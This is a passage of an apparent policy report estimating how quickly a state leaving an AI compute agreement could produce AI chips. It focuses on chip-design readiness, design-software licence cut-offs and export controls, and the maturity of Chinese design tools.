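| Test programs and probe hardware | Find the working processors on each wafer | When the first wafers are finished |
| Package design | Joins processors, memory and circuit board | When the tested processors are ready |
| Firmware and drivers | Start the chip, tune its memory link and let programs use it | When the first packages are finished |
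| Engineers who know the chip | Diagnose faults in all of the above | At any stage, and hard to predict |

Only the first item can delay the masks, so the others add nothing to D as defined earlier, but they can still delay the first useful chip. A team can write test programs while the wafers are being made, so if the tests take t months and the wafers take w months, the extra delay is max(0, t − w). If the wafers take four months, a two-month test program adds no delay and a seven-month one adds three months.

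Without the tests, a factory would waste scarce memory on packages with bad processors. At the 35% yield worked out above for a 950 processor, two untested processors packaged together would both be good only about one time in eight. Engineers generate many of the test patterns from the netlist, so a state that holds the layout but not the netlist would first have to reconstruct much of the netlist's information.

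The Ascend 950 shows that package design is a separate job from processor design. Xu said Huawei would package the same processor with two kinds of memory, one for each version of the chip. The roadmap put nine months between the two launches, a gap Epoch AI attributes mainly to the supply of high-bandwidth memory. The gap therefore shows that a processor in full production can wait a long time for the rest of its package, but not how long package design takes.

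Software and people are the easiest things to overlook. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they still could not complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. The Ascend chips were in mass production and their designers were available. A state that relied on an unfamiliar chip without its designers would probably do worse.

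### How a finished design can fall back down the scale

If the declared fab already makes an AI chip, Td and D are both zero, regardless of the head start and the conversion time. But the state could lose that advantage during the agreement, which might last ten years or more.

The state has least reason to worry about losing its masks, because the factory can usually order a new set from the stored file within weeks or a few months, as it does when masks wear out or become contaminated. Inspectors could count the masks and watch the factory destroy them, but could not confirm that every copy of the file was gone. Destroying the masks would therefore only force the state to order new ones, whereas losing every copy of the file would return the design to level 2 and force engineers to repeat the layout.

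An outdated memory interface can do more damage. Epoch AI notes that the foreign memory stacks Huawei stockpiled in 2024 suit the 910C but not the 950DT, which needs larger and faster stacks. Over a long agreement, memory makers could stop producing an older type of memory that the state's only finished AI chip depends on. The chip would still be at level 4, and the factory could still make processors, but there would be no compatible memory for them. Redesigning the interface requires new layout work and new masks for the piece of silicon that contains it. Huawei has some protection, since it has already paired one processor with two kinds of memory.

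The largest risk for the state is a change of process. Epoch AI expects SMIC to move to N+4 and N+5 over the next five years. If SMIC converted all its N+3 lines, the 950 would drop from level 4 to level 2. The state could then either restore the old process or port the design to the new one, and would presumably choose whichever was faster. Let R be the months needed to restore the old process, P the months needed for a port, H the head start on the port, and F the months needed to prepare the new process for AI chips. The time until the state can order masks is then

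min(R, max(F, P − H))

Suppose R is eight months, P is twelve and F is two. Without a head start on the port, restoring the old process is faster and the state waits eight months. If its designers start the port six months early, the port finishes first and the wait falls to six months. If the factory had kept its old process, the state could have ordered masks at once, so the conversion causes the whole wait in either case.

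Inspectors should therefore care what the factory makes during the agreement, even when it is not making AI chips. Making phone processors on N+3 keeps the process running and its staff in practice, so the factory can still make the 950. The design would go out of date much faster if the agreement moved the factory to an older process and inspectors removed the equipment needed to go back.

If an agreement stopped all AI chip production, a state could still store its design files, but the engineers who wrote the tests and firmware would move to other products or retire. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets tracked production continue, so these engineers would leave slowly or not at all. A state leaving that agreement would have a current design, a working test line and the engineers who run it.

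## Whether design software keeps working after the vendors cut a country off

A state at readiness level 3 or 4 can order masks without using design software. At any lower level, its engineers need synthesis, layout and sign-off software for months, and most of that software comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. If those companies stopped serving the country, most installed copies would keep running until their licence keys expired, probably within a year. The effect on breakout time therefore depends on how much design work remains when the cut-off begins.

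### What stops, and when

Vendors sell access by the seat (one engineer using one tool), by tokens that any engineer can spend on any tool, or through enterprise agreements that bundle many tools for several years, but the length of the licence matters more here than the unit of sale. Customers used to buy perpetual licences and pay 15 to 20% a year for updates, and a customer who skipped the updates kept an older version that still worked. Kundojjala and colleagues explain that between about 2005 and 2015 the vendors moved to time-based licences, under which a customer who stops paying loses the software. Time-based arrangements now account for 70 to 83% of revenue at Synopsys and Cadence. Many of the surviving perpetual copies must be older than the first 7-nanometre processes, which reached volume production in 2018, so they would be of little use for designing an AI chip.

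Design software can stop working before the customer's contract ends, because the key that unlocks it may expire sooner. TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025) relays a Chinese report that Synopsys contracts run for two to three and a half years, with a new key each year. The Chinese report concluded that customers could keep using the tools at least until their contracts ended, which is probably too generous. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, puts a key under the same controls as the software it unlocks, even if the key only renews an existing licence. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing* (2024) describes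 this as treating keys as new exports. A vendor barred from exporting a tool to China is therefore also barred from sending next year's key, even to a customer in the middle of a three-year contract, so an assessment should use the key's expiry date rather than the contract's.

Tools that run on the vendor's servers can stop working the day the vendor closes the account. It is less clear whether export rules cover such tools. Lawyers speaking at a 2026 webinar of the ESD Alliance, the trade body for design software, advised that offering software online does not inherently involve an export, although a download may. Thompson Hine's *BIS Seeks to Further Strengthen Export Controls Targeting China's Advanced Semiconductor Industry* warns that the rule on keys may cover some online software. A vendor unsure whether the rules apply would probably close the account before seeking an answer.

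Customers own the emulators used in verification and keep them on site. But each large system needs software and maintenance costing $3 million to $5 million a year, and the rule on keys also covers hardware keys. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a flagship AI chip needs 6 to 12 months of continuous emulation. Losing the emulators would therefore badly hurt a state at level 0, while a state with a verified logic description could mostly do without them.

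The process files come from the factory. Richardson and Aarne, in *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*, estimate from Chinese industry accounts that factories update their design kits about once a month on average, so a designer cut off from a foreign factory would soon be working with outdated files. In a breakout, the state owns the factory, and its engineers can keep issuing updates. They would have more trouble with a new process, because they would have to describe it in files the software can use without help from the software's makers.

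| What the state relies on | When a cut-off stops it |
|---|---|
| New licences and extra seats | At once |
| Downloads, patches and the vendor's support staff | At once |
| Tools on the vendor's servers | At once, if the vendor closes the account |
| Installed tools with time-based licences | When the key expires |
| Emulators | When the software licence expires, or at the first fault that needs the vendor's parts |
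| Installed tools with perpetual licences | Never, but the version gets older |
| Design blocks already downloaded | Never, but the vendor sends no new ones |
| Frozen RTL, finished layouts and the factory's own process files | Never |

A ban on new licences would matter if the state wanted to enlarge its design team for the breakout. Companies that buy tokens buy enough for peak demand and use 60 to 70% of the pool on average, so they could raise their use by roughly half without buying more. The newest AI features in the tools would quickly use up that spare capacity, because they can multiply a project's token use by three to five.

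### The 2025 cut-off

The United States tried a general cut-off once, for less than six weeks. BIS sent letters to Cadence and Siemens on 23 May 2025, and Synopsys received one on 29 May. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach*, the Cadence letter required a licence for design software (export class 3D991) and related technology, including manuals and technical data (3E991). The requirement applied whenever a party to the deal was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. BIS cited the risk of military use.

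BIS had long used letters of this kind, but they normally named particular customers, and this time it named a whole country. Hawkins reports in *Chip design software makers win US reprieve in China trade deal* that smaller software makers were also covered, and that the White House was responding to China's limits on rare earth exports. Officials gave the companies little detail about what they could still sell.

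The vendors reacted at different speeds. On 29 May a source at a Chinese chip designer could no longer download Cadence's tools or Siemens's Calibre rule checker but could still reach Synopsys's software, according to Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025). That day Synopsys (2025) suspended its financial forecasts. It then blocked sales and deliveries, stopped taking orders and shut Chinese customers out of SolvNetPlus, its support portal, according to an internal letter to its staff in China that Reuters saw and Taipei Times (2025) published. The ban also covered employees of foreign companies working in China. Synopsys based these measures on its "initial interpretation" of the government's letter, so the scope of the cut-off depended on the company's caution as much as on the government's wording.

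TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that by mid-June Synopsys was again selling design blocks and some hardware, and had reopened part of its support portal. Sales of its main design tools remained suspended.

Software already installed in China kept working throughout the cutoff. Kirkland & Ellis advised clients that the letters did not affect installed software, although they barred updates, patches and other services. Caixin reported that existing licences remained usable.

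BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July, after Washington and Beijing agreed to ease restrictions on both sides. Synopsys announced that it was working to restore access, and *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reported that Cadence was doing the same. Siemens was the fastest of the three, announcing on 3 July that it had restored "full access" to software in the two classes and resumed sales and support (Hemmelgarn, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, 2025).

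### What the withdrawal restored

Ning (2025), in *Chinese Chipmakers See Relief as US Lifts EDA Tool Curbs*, gave a narrower account for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In that version, the Commerce Department had freed only tools for processes of 28 nanometres and above, and companies on the US Entity List still needed individual licences. (The Entity List names organisations that exporters may supply only with a licence.)

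Both accounts can be true because of the older export rules. Hemmelgarn's statement promised full access "subject to applicable export control laws and regulations". Under one of those regulations, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, an exporter needs a licence for any chip-design software that it knows a customer will use to design an advanced chip for production in China. For processors, "advanced" means the 16/14-nanometre generation or below. BIS reviews applications from Chinese-owned companies with a presumption of refusal.

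The May letters had added a second requirement, covering every kind of chip, on top of the older rule. Withdrawing them left only the older rule in force. BIS lifted its restrictions on Enterprise Products, a pipeline company, at the same time, and its letter said the company still had to obey all other export rules, including those on end uses. A supplier explaining the position to Chinese customers could easily have shortened it to "28 nanometres and above", since 28 nanometres is the most advanced widely used generation that the older rule doesn't restrict. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Ning is the only source for the figure.

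For an AI chip made at SMIC, the 2025 withdrawal therefore restored very little on paper. The older rule is weaker in practice, because whether it applies depends on what the vendor knows and where the chip will be made. A Chinese company designing a 5-nanometre chip for a factory in Taiwan could buy the tools without a licence under this rule. Several Chinese AI chip companies were still using TSMC and Samsung in November 2026. They probably hold current, lawfully licensed software that can handle advanced processes, and it would keep running after a cut-off until the licence keys expired.

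### How quickly the tools would stop

If every key lasts L months and renewal dates are spread evenly over the year, the share of seats still running t months after a cut-off is

S = max(0, 1 − t/L)

With one-year license keys, three quarters of the seats still run three months after a cutoff, half after six months and none after twelve. The 2025 restrictions lasted 40 days for Cadence and Siemens and 34 for Synopsys, long enough for 9 to 11% of one-year keys to expire. The episode is good evidence of how fast downloads and support disappear, but it is nearly worthless as evidence of what happens when a country's keys run out, because about nine seats in ten didn't need a new key before the restrictions ended.

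| Time since the cut-off | One-year keys | Two-year keys | Three-year keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days (as in 2025) | 89% | 95% | 96% |
| 3 months | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| 6 months | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| 12 months | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| 24 months | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Published estimates of licence length differ, so it is unclear which column to use. Besides the report of yearly keys at Synopsys, Richardson and Aarne found one source that put Huawei's contracts at one year and another that put licences at three years, but both sources were several years old. One-year keys seem the best central assumption, with three years as the cautious case.

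These percentages cover all of a country's seats. A single company may have one enterprise agreement with one renewal date, so its tools from that vendor would all stop working at once. If its key lasts one year, that happens six months after the cutoff on average.

A team also needs tools from more than one vendor. Suppose it depends on Synopsys for synthesis, Cadence for placement and routing, and Siemens for rule checking, with independent renewal dates. The chance that all three license keys are still valid after t months is S³. After six months that chance is one in eight, and the first key expires after three months on average.

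Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that the implementation stage, which turns RTL into a layout, takes four to seven months. A state at level 1 or 2 has roughly that much work left before its last checks. The table shows the chance that the license keys will last until the layout is finished if work on it starts on the day of the cut-off.

| Keys the team depends on | 4-month layout | 7-month layout |
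|---|---|---|
| One, lasting a year | 67% | 42% |
| Three, lasting a year | 30% | 7% |
| Three, lasting three years | 70% | 52% |

A state can also choose which company does the work. If ten companies in the country could each do the layout, and each depended on three yearly keys, the chance that at least one could finish a seven-month job would be about 53%. For a four-month job it would be about 97%. Both figures are on the high side, because they assume renewal dates are independent, which is not fully true, and few countries have ten such companies. But an assessor who looked only at the average company would overestimate the delay in China.

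A new chip design takes 12 to 24 months, so any yearly license key would expire before the design was finished. A state at level 0 must expect to lose its foreign tools partway through. Td, the design time remaining, should then include the months its engineers need to switch to other software and repeat the affected steps.

The effect also depends on when the cut-off starts. If other governments imposed it when a state gave 12 months' notice of withdrawal, every yearly licence key would have expired by the day the state withdrew. With the four-month notice that Finke proposes, two thirds of the seats would still be running on that day. If governments waited until the withdrawal itself, the state could complete a year's design work during the 12-month notice period with full vendor support. Software controls are therefore much more useful to an agreement with a long notice period if its members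 agree in advance to apply them as soon as notice arrives.

### Huawei and the controls of 2019 to 2022

Huawei's case has lasted much longer than the 2025 cut-off, but it is harder to interpret. The United States placed Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and tightened the restrictions in May and August 2020, partly to limit its access to design software. *Cutting Off Our Nose to Spite Our Face* (Fuller 2020), a study for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, forecast that these rules would severely challenge Huawei's ability to design chips, because there was no legal alternative to the American tools anywhere. Fuller was less concerned about manufacturing, where other suppliers might step in fairly soon.

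In August 2022 the United States added a control on software for gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current on and off surrounds the channel the current flows through, which reduces leakage at very small sizes. Samsung uses them in its 3-nanometre chips, and TSMC in its 2-nanometre process. The vendors complained that the wording was unclear, for instance about whether the control covered software that designs both gate-all-around and older transistors. Richardson and Aarne think this ambiguity let vendors comply by removing the gate-all-around functions and keep selling otherwise similar versions.

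The control on design software for gate-all-around transistors has little bearing on a breakout at SMIC, because SMIC's 7- and 6-nanometre-class processes use finFETs, an older type of transistor in which the gate covers three sides of the channel. It would matter for a manufacturer such as Rapidus in Japan, whose 2-nanometre process uses gate-all-around transistors, if the United States applied the same restriction to Japan.

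In 2023, Huawei released a phone with the Kirin 9000S, a processor it designed and SMIC made on a 7-nanometre-class process. Fuller's forecast had implied that this would be very difficult. Richardson and Aarne consider three ways Huawei could have had the design software.

Huawei may have broken the licence protection, though this is ranked as the least likely explanation. An international company risks lawsuits if it sells products designed with pirated tools, and Chinese industry writers have described factories noticing that customers' files were out of date. These obstacles would matter less to a state that had left an agreement, because its factory would cooperate with its designers and it would worry more about sanctions than foreign lawsuits. The explanation's low ranking for Huawei in 2023 should therefore not be carried over to a breakout.

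Huawei may instead have used licences it bought lawfully. Richardson and Aarne report a rumour that it signed a multi-year contract just before the October 2022 controls. A contract signed before the 2019 listing is a less likely explanation, because even a three-year licence would have expired by May 2022, around when the layout of a phone chip on sale in 2023 was probably still in progress. Vendors could also have sold to Huawei after 2019, since the US government can license sales to listed companies. Hawkins quotes Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, who in 2025 called design software "one of the few remaining inputs to Huawei's chip development left untouched", but did not explain who had been selling what. However, Synopsys's managers have spoken of Chinese companies they "cannot sell to", which presumably include Huawei.

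Richardson and Aarne favour a third possibility, that the software came through shell companies and other intermediaries, since BIS has too few staff and poor databases and would struggle to catch them. Illegal sales did happen in this period. BIS found that Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold or lent controlled products 56 times to an alias of a listed military university.

Chinese software is a poor explanation for this chip, because the tools Huawei and its partners announced in March 2023 were for 14 nanometres and above, according to Caixin.

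None of the explanations is firmly proven, and several could be true at once, but they all have the same implication for breakout time. Huawei, with strong engineers and access to a domestic factory, completed a 7-nanometre-class design within about four years of a targeted ban. SMIC's manufacturing work probably took up part of that time, so the software restrictions delayed Huawei by at most about four years, and possibly by far less.

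Richardson and Aarne make a related objection to the belief that the software bans worked. Every such ban up to then had come with hardware restrictions. Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories as well as its design tools, and they suspect that analysts blamed the software ban for damage done by the loss of the factories. The 2025 letters came closer to testing software restrictions alone, but the restrictions ended before most keys could expire. A long cut-off of software alone has never happened, so the figures in the tables above are based on licence terms, not on a real case.

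### The rules at the end of 2026

*US Extends AI Export Controls to Chip Design Software* (Hart, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the United States had quietly extended its controls to chip-design tools that week, but it named no rule, notice or official. Nothing else in the record supports the claim. The ESD Alliance's review in June listed no new control on design software for 2026. In November BIS published a large rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its summary covers data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, exports of advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand), and checks by chip factories on their customers. On Morrison Foerster's reading, the closest the rule comes to design tools is a licence requirement for software "related" to advanced chips in those five countries.

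Synopsys also appeared to still be selling in China. Its chief product management officer, Ravi Subramanian, told Nikkei Asia in October that the company was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to build AI-assisted design tools for the Chinese market.

The United States very probably adopted no general new control on design software in 2026. Some doubt remains because BIS can act by private letter, as it did in 2025. But those letters became public within days because Cadence and Synopsys had to tell their shareholders.

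A change in ownership rules could have a similar effect, even if the rules aren't specific to software. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, then suspended this rule as part of the trade deal. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) gives 9 November 2026 as the end of the suspension, unless BIS prolongs it. An assessor working after that date should check whether BIS did so, because design companies covered by the rule would lose their vendors if it came back into force.

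The standing controls that bear most directly on an AI chip made in China are these:

| Control | Year | What it covers | Effect on a 7-nanometre-class AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry for Huawei | 2019 | All US-controlled software for Huawei | Huawei's suppliers need a licence |
| Class 3D006 | 2022 | Design software for gate-all-around transistors | None while SMIC uses finFETs |
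| Class 3D992 | 2024 | Software for designing packages with several chips | Affects the joining of processors and memory |
| Class 3D993 | 2024 | Design software for printing a layer in several passes | Affects SMIC, which prints its finest layers this way |
| Advanced-chip end-use rule | 2024 | Design software known to be for advanced chips made in China | Applies to every designer using SMIC's advanced lines |

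How much of this applies to another country depends mainly on whether Washington takes part in the cut-off. US export rules cover American software wherever it is, so BIS could send letters like those of 2025 about any country. South Korea, Taiwan and Japan buy from the same three vendors and have had no reason to prepare for losing them. Their tools would be up to date when a cut-off began, but they would have fewer domestic alternatives than China when the license keys expired.

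If the United States left an agreement, other governments could do little to slow it by cutting off design software. Synopsys and Cadence are American companies, and Siemens runs its software business from Texas. The German government could pressure the parent company, but the programs, the engineers and the means of issuing license keys would be within Washington's reach. For a breakout at TSMC Arizona or Intel, the assessor can set the delay from lost design software at zero.

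## Whether domestic design software can replace the foreign tools

Once a state's licence keys expire, its engineers can finish a chip only with software that no foreign vendor can switch off. Apart from the United States, only China has companies that sell design software for nearly every step of chip design. The Chinese companies' weakest products turn a logic description into a layout, and these are the tools a state at readiness level 1 or 2 needs most. No Chinese company is publicly known to have produced a 7-nanometre AI chip with Chinese software alone.

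### What Chinese companies offer for each step

Stewart Randall of the consultancy Intralink, writing in TechNode (2025), counted at least 60 Chinese design-software companies, more than in the rest of the world combined. Together they covered nearly every type of tool, but the tools that had passed customers' trials were mostly for analogue chips or older processes. Empyrean, the leading Chinese vendor, and its rival Primarius advertised support for 7 and even 5 nanometres, though Randall pointed out that this covered only part of the work.

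The table sets the usual foreign tools beside the main Chinese candidates. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence discussed below.

| Step | Foreign standard | Chinese candidates | Most advanced process publicly supported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Synopsys VCS, Cadence Xcelium, Siemens Questa | X-Epic, UniVista | Does not depend on the process | Moderate |
| Emulation | Cadence Palladium, Synopsys ZeBu, Siemens Veloce | HyperS2C | Does not depend on the process | Large |
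| Synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler, Cadence Genus | Giga Design Automation | 14 nm, by Huawei's account | Large |
| Placement and routing | Cadence Innovus, Synopsys Fusion Compiler | Xinxingji's AmazeSys | 14 nm, by Huawei's account | Large |
| Timing | Synopsys PrimeTime | Empyrean, Giga Design Automation | 14 nm, by Huawei's account | Large |
| Extraction of wire resistance and capacitance | Synopsys StarRC, Cadence Quantus | Phlexing's GloryEX | Used on a real chip project, process undisclosed | Moderate |
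| Power | Synopsys RedHawk, Cadence Voltus | Phlexing's GloryBolt | Used on a real chip project, process undisclosed | Moderate |
| Physical checks | Siemens Calibre | Empyrean's Argus | Undisclosed | Moderate |
| Analogue design | Cadence Virtuoso | Empyrean, Primarius | 5 nm claimed for parts of the work | Smallest |

Simulators work on the RTL, so a state with slow simulators can make up part of the difference by running more computers at once. Those computers may not need to be foreign. *Sanctions-defying chip design tools* describes software from X-Epic, a verification specialist, that runs on Chinese processors from Huawei and Phytium.

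Emulators are harder to replace because they are machines as well as programs. In October 2026 Empyrean agreed to put 150 million yuan (about $23 million) and its stake in the emulation company S2C into S2C's competitor HyperSilicon. Empyrean said it wanted to fill a gap in emulation, according to 每日经济新闻's *华大九天：拟以1.5亿元及所持思尔芯7.78%股权增资亚科鸿禹* (2026). S2C and HyperSilicon merged in November as HyperS2C and raised 500 million yuan from investors, according to 证券时报's *AI算力需求爆发催生EDA产业整合潮再起*. S2C had built China's first emulator for large companies, but its machines have relied on big programmable chips from American suppliers, so a wider export ban could stop new machines from being built.

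Empyrean is buying control of Easy-Logic, whose main product, Easylogic ECO, makes late corrections to a chip's logic. When engineers find a fault after layout has begun, the program works out a small patch to the netlist so they need not synthesise everything again. 财经网's *301269，宣布重要收购！* (2026) reports that the program supports 5 nanometres and has nearly 100 commercial customers. Those customers presumably use it alongside synthesis software from Synopsys or Cadence, so its support for 5 nanometres is weak evidence that a Chinese company can do the synthesis itself at that size.

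Placement and routing gets much harder between 14 and 7 nanometres, especially without EUV machines. SMIC prints its finest layers in several passes, so the software must assign each wire to a pass and keep wires that share a pass far enough apart. One badly placed cell can leave no legal assignment for the wires around it. In October 2026 Empyrean bought 6.9% of Xinxingji, which sells the placement-and-routing program AmazeSys. According to 陈 (2026), in *瞄准布局布线环节 国产EDA龙头华大九天1.49亿元参股芯行纪*, Empyrean told shareholders that well-known Chinese chip designers had tested AmazeSys and that Xinxingji worked closely with the main Chinese factories. Empyrean also conceded that Chinese vendors of placement-and-routing software still trailed the international level. That concession is stronger evidence than the praise, because a company justifying a purchase has good reason to praise what it is buying.

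For the sign-off tools, accuracy matters more than optimisation. A timing program adds up the delays of cells and wires, using data from the factory and the extraction program. Factories have compared the foreign programs' predictions with real chips for years, which gives those programs an advantage. A Chinese vendor can catch up only if a factory shares its measurements, which SMIC has a strong reason to do.

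Chinese design software is most complete for analogue circuits. *华大九天收购奇捷科技，加速数字EDA布局* (杨, 2026) reports that Empyrean has full tool sets for analogue, memory, radio and display circuits, but gaps in its digital tool chain. An AI processor is mostly digital and needs analogue tools mainly for its interface blocks.

### The record since 2023

Huawei made its best-known claim in February 2023, when its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that the company and its partners had finished Chinese replacements for design tools used at 14 nanometres and above. According to The Star's *Huawei's software heralds breakthrough* (2023), they still had to complete full verification that year.

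SiCarrier, a Shenzhen equipment maker with close links to Huawei, attracted similar attention in October 2025, when its subsidiary Qiyunfang launched two design programs. Engineers use them to draw circuit diagrams and lay out circuit boards, so they replace none of the tools in the table above.

Empyrean has tried to complete its digital chain by buying into other companies.

| Date | Target | Deal | What Empyrean would gain |
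|---|---|---|---|
| March to July 2025 | Xpeedic | Planned takeover, abandoned | Simulation of packages and whole systems |
| October 2026 | Xinxingji | 149 million yuan for 6.9% | Placement and routing |
| October 2026 | HyperSilicon | 150 million yuan and a stake in S2C, for 15.7% in total | Emulation |
| November 2026 | Easy-Logic | 219 million yuan, raising its stake to 73.9% | Late logic corrections |

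The dates of the Xpeedic bid come from the news site DoNews. The three deals of 2026 cost about $78 million in cash, while Synopsys paid $35 billion for the simulation company Ansys in 2025. A 6.9% stake also gives Empyrean little power to make AmazeSys work smoothly with Empyrean's own programs, and that integration is much of what customers pay the big vendors for.

Many of the Chinese design tools launched in 2026 were for stacked chips. Huawei's LogicFolding splits a circuit across stacked layers of silicon to shorten its wires, as part of a plan the company calls the Tau Scaling Law. Huawei hopes to match the density of 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031 without EUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Peking University builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's LogicFolding architecture* (2026). TrendForce reports that Peking University researchers built a prototype layout tool for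 such chips and found that it cut total wire length by 30% on open test designs. Empyrean's Argus checks stacked layouts against the factory's rules. In September UniVista launched a layout program that can handle stacked chips with billions of gates. 凤凰网's *国产EDA再突破！国内首款三维芯片物理设计工具发布* (2026) describes the program as made for China's own advanced processes.

Huawei itself thinks this work is far from finished. According to 东方财富网's *华为黄宇：韬定律最大挑战在于EDA工具* (2026), Huang Yu, the company's chief scientist for design software, called the tools the biggest challenge for the Tau plan. Analysts quoted in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) also expect Chinese vendors to find it very hard to break the American companies' hold. But a breakout does not depend on the stacked chips, because a conventional flat processor like the one in the Ascend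 950 is more than fast enough. An assessor should therefore give launches of this kind little weight.

On 24 November 2026, He Qing, the chairman of the Hangzhou company Phlexing, announced that Huawei had connected Phlexing's software with other Chinese tools and tested the chain on an actual chip project. Phlexing's GloryEX calculates the resistance and capacitance of a chip's wires, and its GloryBolt checks whether the power supply stays steady. TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) reports that the project brought together chip designers, factories and packaging companies. He Qing called it the industry's first successful integration of a Chinese tool chain. If he is right, the tools Huawei announced in 2023 had probably not worked together as one chain until then.

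Huawei and Phlexing have also been developing process design kits together since 2024, so some of the slow work of fitting Chinese tools to Chinese factories is already under way. They added 27 features to their products in 2025 and 37 in 2026, and plan another 30 for 2027, according to 凤凰网. So many additions suggest that the tools still lacked things designers wanted. He did not give the chip's process, how it compared with a version made using foreign tools, or whether a factory had produced it.

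### How to test a vendor's claim

An assessor can judge a claim by finding out four things about it.

A factory's acceptance of a domestic tool for sign-off is the most informative evidence that it can replace a foreign one. Before accepting a layout checker, the factory's engineers run it on layouts with known faults and count how many it misses. For a timing tool, they make test circuits and compare the measured delays with the predicted ones. A factory that accepts a tool risks its own production time on the results, whereas a vendor's advertised "support" for a process may mean only that the program can read the process files.

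The assessor also needs to know whether a team has taped out a chip using the whole chain of Chinese programs. A single Chinese program can work well between two American ones because they correct or catch its mistakes. When every program is new, small errors in the wire data can become timing errors, with no trusted tool to reveal them.

The manufacturing process matters because success at 28 nanometres is weak evidence of success at 7. The last thing to find out is how much worse the design's speed, power use and area are than those of the same design made with foreign tools. Engineers usually report all three together, as PPA (power, performance and area), and a figure for only one can hide a loss in the others.

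| Claim | Accepted for sign-off? | Whole chain? | Process | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's tools, 2023 | Not stated | Yes, but verification was unfinished | 14 nm | Not stated |
| Easylogic ECO | Not stated | No, one task | 5 nm | Not stated |
| AmazeSys | Not stated, but works with Chinese factories | No, one step | Not stated | Empyrean concedes a general gap |
| Huawei and Phlexing, 2026 | Not stated | Linked on a real project, tape-out not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

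Public evidence probably overstates the capabilities of domestic vendors and understates Huawei's. Vendors want customers and investors, so they announce products early. Huawei has more to lose from publicity and may use internal tools that it never sells.

### What a worse layout would cost

Weaker software can still produce a useful chip. An imprecise extraction program, for example, forces engineers to assume that every wire is slower than it probably is, so they compensate with larger gates and a lower clock speed.

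If Chinese tools produced a version of the Ascend 950 processor that was 20% larger and 20% slower, the share of working processors would fall from 35% to 29% at the defect rate used earlier (0.26 per square centimetre). Each wafer would also hold a sixth fewer processors, so it would yield about two thirds as many working ones and 54% as much computing power.

Such a loss could ruin a commercial product, but it would matter much less for a breakout in China. At 54% of its 2026 output, Huawei would need ten days rather than about five to make the 13,000 H100-equivalents for the example training run. The delay would be longer in a country with a smaller factory. If the factory could make 20,000 H100-equivalents a year, the same loss would increase production time from about eight months to more than fourteen.

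Timing errors that go unnoticed are more dangerous than a known penalty. If a signal arrives too late, operators can slow the chip's clock and still use the chip. But if a signal arrives too early, it can overwrite a value that the next register has not finished storing. Slowing the clock does not fix this, so the team would have to revise the design and manufacture the chip again. Engineers can guard against early signals by adding small delays, but only if the timing program identifies roughly where they are needed.

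### How long a switch would take

Let W be the months of layout work left with foreign tools, q the months engineers need to set up the domestic tools for the process, and s the factor by which those tools lengthen the work. Suppose a team starts a version of the layout in the domestic tools on the day of the cut-off, while continuing its work in the foreign ones. It finishes in W months if its licence keys last that long, and in q + sW months if they do not.

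For example, suppose W is five months, q is three months and s is 1.5. The layout then takes either 5 or 10.5 months. The longer time is more likely, because three independent one-year keys would all last five months about one time in five. If the factory needs nine months before it can take masks, a 5-month layout causes no delay and a 10.5-month layout causes a delay of 1.5 months. A team that waited until its first key expired, say after three months, would finish in month 13.5 and delay the factory by 4.5 months.

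These values are illustrative, because nobody has published measurements of q or s for a 7-nanometre chip. Running both versions also takes nearly twice as many layout engineers. Huawei could do that, and its joint kits with Phlexing may already have brought q close to zero for SMIC's processes. A cautious assessor should therefore use zero months for Huawei. Three to six months seems reasonable for a smaller Chinese company that has always used foreign tools.

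The calculation assumes that a complete domestic chain of design tools will work at the required process. That is likely at 14 nanometres but plausible and unproven at 7, so the assessor should run a second case in which the chain fails and design work stops until engineers have repaired the tools.

### Whether export controls speed up replacement

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens had over 90% of design-software sales in China in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, according to Randall. At that pace they would still have about 70% in 2031. The timing of the fall is uncertain, because *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma?* (Kleinhans, 2022) already assumed an 80% share for 2021 in its upper estimate of the Chinese market ($1.9 billion).

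Market share is a poor guide to what China could manage in an emergency. For most of those years Chinese companies could legally buy the foreign tools and had little reason to choose weaker domestic ones. Randall thinks this is also why the Chinese tools stayed weak. New design software has many faults that appear only when customers use it on real chips, so a vendor without customers cannot find them. In Randall's account, the 2025 cut-off was good for Chinese software companies but very bad for the chip designers who would have to use their products.

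American Affairs (2026) argues more broadly that US controls pushed Chinese companies, ministries and local governments to develop the whole chip sector on a shorter timetable. Its clearest example is factory equipment, which it calls Beijing's top industrial priority, so the argument applies only partly to design software.

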